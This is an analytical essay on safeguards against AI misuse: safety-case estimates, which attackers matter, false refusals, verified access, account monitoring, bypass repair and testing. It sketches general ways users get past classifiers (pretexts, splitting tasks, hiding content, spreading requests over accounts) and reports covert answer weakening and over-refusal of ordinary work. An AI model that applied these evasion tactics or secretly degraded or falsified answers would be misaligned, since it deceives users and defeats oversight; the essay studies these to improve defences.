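One person needed 30 hours to get past Anthropic's strongest classifiers, but a company can't estimate how much misuse to expect from that figure alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

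The company asks specialists to write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Expert testers try to get the answers, and the company records how many each tester gets and how long it takes. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever the company would have banned one, it adds time to that tester's record, based on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks.

The company then estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work with an unguarded model. Suppose the attacker makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

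chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days.

The attacker makes the same progress, but later. Some attackers will give up before they succeed, so the company also needs to estimate how long people will keep trying. The annual risk is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage each success would do. The risk the assistant adds is that total minus the risk that would exist without it.

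Suppose 100 people make a serious attempt each year. Twenty would keep going for at least 60 days, five of those for at least 200, and one for 400. With an unguarded assistant, an attempt has a 10% chance of success if it lasts at least 60 days and no chance otherwise, so two attempts a year succeed on average. If evading the safeguards takes another 140 days, only five people last long enough, and the average falls to 0.5. Without the assistant, it would take 400 days to have the same 10% chance, and the average would be 0.1. The assistant therefore adds 1.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them.

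### Which attackers the safety case covers

Clymer and colleagues' example covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that the assistant can push risk above the company's limit only by helping novices along one particular route. This treats the harm that AI adds by helping skilled users as negligible in the sum over groups.

That assumption is harder to defend for the strongest models of 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A company with such a model would need a second safety case for those attackers, with separate estimates of how many there are, how persistent they are and how likely they are to succeed.

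The company would also have to decide how much help is too much. In April, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons referred to giving "significant help" to groups such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and revised it in May. By September, the test was whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, but still restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities.

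Delay is also a weaker deterrent for a team. The 200 days of work in the example would take one person more than six months, but ten people would finish in 20 days if they could divide it evenly. They might also be paid a salary, which would make them less likely to lose interest.

Even for novices, the method depends on who does the testing. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent, on average, than individual novice attackers, but a small team can still miss what a large population finds. Suppose one novice in 200 would find a quick bypass, and each tester is twice as likely to find it. A team of 20 testers would miss it about 82% of the time, but about five of 1,000 novices would find it. Clymer and colleagues reduce this risk by continuing the tests after release, opening them to the public and letting testers look for jailbreaks online.

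The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which stops being true when people share a bypass. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. In their example, attackers still have so much work to do that risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a company that responds within one month is in time. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

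### The many or the few

AI developers have given novices a lot of attention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers released some models with stronger safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial of how much a new model helped novices plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection chose the virus and the novice attacker to provide "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". That is a sensible way to design a persuasive test, but it doesn't show that novices pose the greatest danger.

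Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson think the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" has gone too far. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they say this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

One argument for concentrating on skilled attackers is that about 95% of the novices in the laboratory trial failed, even with AI and a fully equipped laboratory. But 5% of a large group can still be a lot of people. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They base this on their team's experience rather than a measurement, but Rodriguez and colleagues' findings also suggest that better advice would have helped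 more novices succeed.

A modest improvement matters more for someone who was already likely to succeed. This weakens the argument that safeguards should concentrate on novices because specialists already know most of what a model could tell them. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance doubles but rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If it raises an expert's chance from 20% to 25%, the increase is five points, or 50 times as much.

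The number of steps in an attack also affects which group matters more. *Who Should We Fear More* presents a model of biological attacks in which an attacker has to succeed at every step. This makes powerful attackers the most likely source of an attack, even though weaker ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version has 1,000 novices with a 50% chance of success at each step, and 50 experts with a 95% chance:

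| Steps required | Novices who succeed | Experts who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 31 | 39 |
| 3 | 125 | 43 |

Suppose AI does five of the ten steps, leaving five for the user. Experts still account for more of the successes than novices, so they remain the greater threat. But AI has added about 30 successes among novices and only nine among experts, so a safeguard that withheld this help would mostly stop novices.

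This changes if an expert's success does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a novice's. That might well happen if experts alone could design a new pathogen. It is less likely with a known pathogen, because experts and novices would be trying to make the same thing.

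## How should safeguards be designed, given who gets round them?

Most of the people an AI safeguard blocks mean no harm, but they have a task to finish, and some will look for a way around the safeguard. A company can start by giving these people less reason to try. It then has to stop the determined users who remain, who will tell the model whatever gets it to comply.

### How often safeguards interrupt honest work

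When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. If every session carried a 5% chance of interruption, someone who opened 20 sessions a month would have about a 64% chance of at least one. The actual chance depended on the user's work, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology. A biologist might have been interrupted every day, far more often than an accountant.

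The 5% includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so it is not a rate of false refusals. That term can also mean two things. Suppose a classifier checks a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks 95 of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are then harmless. Customers care about the 1%, while the company's investigators care about the 99%, because they have to look through all those harmless requests to find an attacker.

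Companies tend to publish changes in these rates rather than the rates themselves. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that users of its coding agent would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gave no rates in its safety overview.

Part of Anthropic's improvement came from changing its rules to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. In June, the US government had restricted Fable 5 after learning that researchers had prompted it to look for such vulnerabilities. A programmer who talked Fable 5 into searching her own code for flaws in July was getting round a safeguard, but by the autumn the same search would have been an intended use of the product.

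Comparing Fable with Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, is another way to measure how much safeguards hinder honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a much smaller gap on a test of scientific work, 74.6% against 75.3%, which could easily be chance. Benchmark tasks aren't attempts to cause harm, so any real gap is work that honest users lose. The gap would be wider if the safeguards refused tasks instead of passing them to a weaker model.

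### Partial answers and reasons

Grosse and Ebert found that about two-thirds of the British chatbot users who had met a refusal had tried to get past one. The survey didn't compare kinds of refusal, so it can't show whether a different response would have satisfied more of these people.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two ways to respond when a user with ordinary access asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. In the first, the system tells the user that it has flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing the request if the warning seems wrong, and links to the company's verification programme. In the second, the model declines to write the demonstration but offers to help the user find out whether their systems have the flaw and how to fix it.

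The second response is a partial answer. It tells a system administrator who only wanted to know whether she was at risk what she needed, so she has no reason to try again, and it gives almost nothing to someone who wanted to break into a stranger's server. But it does little for an administrator who has to show a sceptical manager that the flaw is real. It is also riskier in a field where the facts themselves are dangerous, because a patient user can combine several partial answers into a complete one.

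The advice to rephrase is harder to defend because it helps honest users who worded something badly but also encourages everyone else to attempt a verbal bypass. The link to verification is better in this respect because users must provide evidence, not just a new story.

Giving clear reasons for a refusal creates a similar problem. Suppose a request contains ten details, any one of which might have triggered the classifier, and the user removes them one at a time. Finding the detail that triggered it takes 5.5 tries on average. A refusal that names the detail cuts this to one, whether the user is a toxicology student or a poisoner. A broad reason, such as "this looks like exploit development", reveals less and still lets an honest user know whether to reword the request, apply for access or give up.

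To find out whether a response reduces users' desire to circumvent a safeguard or only teaches them what to say, a company could randomly vary the response and look at what they ask for next. If they ask for something safer, rather than the same thing with a new story, the response has changed what they want from the model. Counting attempts alone could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people get a flat refusal, 500 of them ask again for the same thing, and 10% of those succeed, which makes 50 bypasses. Another 1,000 people get a detailed reason for the refusal. Only 380 of them ask again, but 20% of those succeed because they know what to change, which makes 76 bypasses. The explanation has reduced attempts by 24% but increased successful bypasses by 52%.

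### Appeals

An appeal gives a blocked user an alternative to circumventing the safeguard, but current appeal options are fairly limited. People rejected from Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Approved users can contact support if a clearly defensive request still fails.

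Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but honest applicants then don't know what evidence to provide. Anthropic's approach of listing the evidence it wants seems better, at least where outsiders can check that evidence, because someone who learns that a company accepts a particular security certificate still has to obtain it.

Even a two-day appeal will often be too slow to help someone whose request was blocked. The hospital staff who shared passwords had patients waiting, and a programmer with a deadline will probably reword the request or use another model. Appeals may be more useful for correcting the rule. If 40 nurses appeal the same kind of refusal, the company has 40 examples it can use to retrain its classifier.

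### Who gets verified access

With verified access, the provider vets users instead of relying on what they say about themselves. Anthropic offers it for cybersecurity through its Mythos models and less restricted versions of Opus and Sonnet. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, requires separate approval.

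| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | 25 users |
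| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra, and a specialised cyber model | The newest cyber model needs further approval |

OpenAI's Blue users must choose between a model that refuses less and the more capable Astra. OpenAI describes this as temporary, but it is a reasonable way to treat users whom a company has checked only lightly.

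No tier removes every safeguard. Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in all of them, and approved users may still have legitimate requests refused. Its cybersecurity programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place, so life scientists have to apply to a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic sends other users' requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research when the company revised its safeguards in August 2026.

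Some of the people left out have good reasons for asking. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and everyone in regions where Daybreak isn't available. Anthropic excludes free accounts, and a freelance penetration tester can apply only for the Defense tier, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements would exclude a criminal who had just set up a company, but also two excellent testers who had left their jobs to start a firm less than a year ago.

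The two cybersecurity programmes also don't help a novelist who wants a gory scene or a student writing a toxicology essay. Few of these people would send a company their passport to get one answer anyway. A more accurate classifier would help them much more than a verification scheme.

Slow verification can also lead to the workarounds it is meant to prevent. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but Red Team reviews have been taking longer because of demand. In the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, employees used one another's accounts while they waited for their own.

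People who can't get access to Mythos 5 may still be able to use its results. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes products in which Mythos examines code, gives the user only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. A person has to approve each fix. This covers much of what a defender needs. An attacker could submit somebody else's code and learn where it is weak, but would then have to write the exploit without the model's help.

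### Stolen and lent accounts

Anyone who can borrow or steal an approved account can use its access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release. The group used one member's access as an Anthropic contractor, along with leaked information about the company's past practices, to guess where the model was located. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

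Nobody needed a jailbreak, so a better classifier on the public model would have made no difference. Both companies have since set strict rules for securing approved accounts. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the secret keys that connect their programs to Claude at least every seven days. Someone who steals a key at a random moment could then use it for three and a half days on average, instead of indefinitely. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

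OpenAI requires individual members to register at least one physical security key to their account, though they can also sign in by other password-free methods. A security key is a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy to another machine. According to an article carried by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes such devices, they make compromised accounts much harder to create and resell. That is plausible for passwords stolen in bulk, but a key offers less protection once its owner has signed in on a computer that an attacker already controls.

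An account's owner can still lend access by signing in and handing over the laptop, or by typing in a friend's questions. An identity check at the start doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms who applied. OpenAI forbids approved users to share or sell their access, and Anthropic treats serving customers without permission as grounds for removal. These rules deter people who value their access, but a reseller with other accounts may not mind losing one.

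Limiting the number of approved users helps because each one adds risk. If each person in an approved team has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their account or lending it, a team of 75 has about a 31% chance per year of at least one incident, and a team of 25 about 12%. The companies therefore still need to monitor approved users, arguably more closely than others, because fewer safeguards restrict them.

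### Judging the answer rather than the story

A classifier that checks the model's output is a good defence against people who rely on pretexts, whether they are amateurs or experienced liars. A user can invent a profession, a deadline or a dying relative to get malware, but the invention doesn't change what the code does, so the classifier can work without most of the user's story.

However well trained, an output classifier can't tell from the text alone whether an answer will be used legitimately or maliciously. The exploit a penetration tester needs for an authorised test may be identical to the one a criminal hacker would use. The classifier has to block both or allow both, unless the company knows something else about the user. Output classifiers and verified access therefore work best together, with the classifier blocking the exploit by default and the access programme lifting the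 block for the tester.

Determined users can still divide a task into parts that look harmless separately, or use a technical bypass to hide the content from the classifier. The first method tends to suit subject experts, who know which parts they need, and the second suits programmers. Others will switch to an open-weight model that has no classifier.

### Watching the whole account

Monitoring an account across many requests can help identify malicious users when a single request can't. Suppose 2% of an honest user's requests look suspicious, compared with 6% of a malicious user's. One suspicious request is poor evidence of malice. But if each user sends 100 requests and the company investigates anyone with six or more suspicious ones, it will investigate about 56% of the malicious users and only 1.5% of the honest ones.

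If the malicious user instead spreads the same 100 requests evenly over five accounts, the chance that any account reaches six suspicious requests is less than 1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the requests are independent, but the example shows why pooled accounts are valuable to attackers and why monitoring needs some way to link accounts. Monitoring works best against amateurs who make many clumsy attempts and criminals who need the model every day from an account they can't easily replace. Someone who wants one answer and gets it on the first try with a good pretext will probably escape notice.

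Safety monitoring reduces honest users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic's 30-day retention of conversations lines up with a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts". A law firm or hospital might refuse to use a model on those terms.

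Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer does any human review. That could work well when the suspect is a rogue employee, but a customer that is itself the suspect, such as a front company, would be reviewing its own activity.

Monitoring can also lead to a milder response than a ban. For example, Astra has stricter refusals for users whom OpenAI has flagged, covering a wider range of topics with both good and bad uses. This harms a wrongly flagged user much less than losing the account would. But if the company doesn't tell users it has flagged them, they can't get a mistake corrected and may conclude that the model has become worse.

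### Repairing shared bypasses

Because malicious users borrow so many of their methods, fixing a published bypass can stop many of them at once. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days of the government's order. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

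Anthropic's own tests had found that weaker models could do everything shown in the report. If so, the repair prevented very little harm while making ordinary programming more annoying. The company still had a strong reason to make the repair, because the government's order had taken Fable off the market.

Even a small increase in the rate of false refusals can affect many requests. If a company handles 50 million requests a day and a repair wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of them, it causes 5,000 extra false refusals daily. That might be justified if the repair closes a route to a pathogen, but not if it stops 20 people a day from getting help that a free model would give them. Each extra refusal also uses up some of people's compliance budget, so a crude repair can lead more people to start circumventing safeguards even as it stops some who already do.

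It makes sense to fix a severe bypass immediately, even crudely, and refine the repair afterwards. Minor ones can wait for a precise fix. Under a similar proposal, Anthropic would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock, and it invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through a reporting programme. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, so that a repaired weakness doesn't come back with the next release.

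Fixing bypasses is least effective against people who invent their own and keep them private, because the company can't fix a bypass it hasn't noticed. A fix also comes too late to stop anyone who needed the bypass only once.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Classifiers, monitoring and repairs can't protect an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it, and that person can remove its trained refusals. The developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities.

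Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter a good deal if the failed tasks were the hardest, most dangerous ones. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that breaking into software draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, which no developer of a coding model would want to remove. Removal could work better where the harm depends on a few specialised facts, as it may in parts of virology.

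Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data stops people who need the model to supply knowledge they lack. It also stops anyone who has merely downloaded a copy with the refusals removed, since removing refusals doesn't restore an ability the model never learned. Skilled users can supply the missing material themselves, by training the model further or including it with the request, and an expert will often know it already. Users of any skill level can also switch to another model.

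Removing a dangerous ability from a model takes it away from honest security workers as well as attackers, and verified access can't restore it because the model no longer has it. The developer would have to train a second version for those workers and keep its weights private. For a closed model, a classifier could give much the same protection more selectively, since the company can lift it for approved users. For an open-weight model only a few months behind the best closed ones, removal may be the only safeguard that still works after people download the weights.

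### Should a model mislead people instead of refusing?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving people plausible but wrong information often works better than refusing. A determined user can easily recognise a refusal and will look for another route, but may waste time on a wrong answer, confident that it will work.

They present this as an observation, but their experiment did not test it. The experiment compared people who had AI models with people who didn't, and assigned nobody to receive misleading answers. It also gives a reason to doubt the idea. Participants could consult several models, 83.1% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A misleading answer from one model would often have conflicted with a correct one from another.

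Better support comes from the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where wrong advice from AI models led novices to use the wrong pieces of DNA. The advice wasn't meant to mislead anyone, but it had the effect Zhang and colleagues have in mind. The people it misled were honest, since all were volunteers doing as the researchers asked.

The same would happen in ordinary use. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, 100 of them with harmful aims, and a classifier flags 90 of those 100 and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 111 honest users for every malicious one. If the model gives every flagged user a false answer, and one in 20 of the honest ones acts on it without checking, the company will have misled 500 people about toxins, infections or medicines. If two-thirds of the flagged malicious users check with another model, the company will have misled 30 of them,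 and a refusal would have stopped some of those 30.

Misleading answers would also fool novices, honest or not, but not experts, who would notice the mistakes. Once the practice became known, attackers could test a model with questions whose answers they already knew. Honest users usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they couldn't protect themselves this way.

Anthropic tried a milder approach with Fable 5, weakening some of its answers about developing frontier language models without announcing it. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), and it abandoned the practice within days of the launch. It also promised to give programmers a reason for each refusal.

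The best argument for hidden safeguards is in Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless called its decision to use a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". A false answer would be a more serious breach of trust than a weak one, because the user might act on it.

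A company could give false answers only to accounts it had already found to be malicious, to waste their time without revealing that it had caught them. Even this is risky, because one reseller's account can serve many customers, some of whom may be honest. A ban would cut off the honest customers too, but it wouldn't leave them with false results. Companies can keep their detection methods secret without giving false answers about biology.

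### Testing with the people who matter

Most safeguard tests rely on people who are skilled at breaking safeguards. Professional testers are well suited to finding weaknesses, but they can't show how many beginners would give up, how far a biologist without programming skills would get, or whether a fix that stops copied jailbreaks also hinders people who write their own.

A more informative test would recruit separate groups, such as ordinary chatbot users, subject experts with no technical skill, programmers with no subject knowledge, and professional red teamers. Each group would try to get the same harmless information from a model that the company had set up to withhold it. The company would pay people who succeeded, so that they didn't stop out of boredom, and would suspend accounts as it usually does. It would also give some of the beginners a published bypass, because many real attackers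 start with one.

The results should show how many people in each group succeeded by a given time. These figures are invented:

| Testers | Succeeded within 1 hour | Within 10 hours | Within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Ordinary users with a published bypass | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Subject experts | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Programmers | 3% | 15% | 45% |
| Professional red teamers | 10% | 50% | 85% |

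With groups of equal size, the overall success rate after 40 hours would be about 40%, which describes none of them well, so the separate rows are much more useful. The company should first repair the published bypass, which helps an ordinary user more than years of training in biology would. Subject experts have most of their successes in the first ten hours, probably by using pretexts, so a classifier that judges outputs might stop many of them. Programmers improve with time, which makes limits on repeated attempts more valuable. The company could also use these rates as the chance of bypass when it adds up harm by group.

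The average time taken by testers who succeed leaves out the effort of those who fail. Suppose two of 50 testers succeed after five hours each, and the other 48 give up after 30 hours each. An average of five hours makes the safeguard seem weak, although the group spent 1,450 hours in total, or 725 hours per success. Results from small groups are also uncertain. If none of 50 beginners succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, which would be a lot of people on a service with millions of users.

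The same trial should include people with legitimate tasks that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a nurse asking about an overdose or an administrator checking a server. They would work under the same safeguards, and the company would record how many finished, how many reworded a refused request and how many switched to another model.
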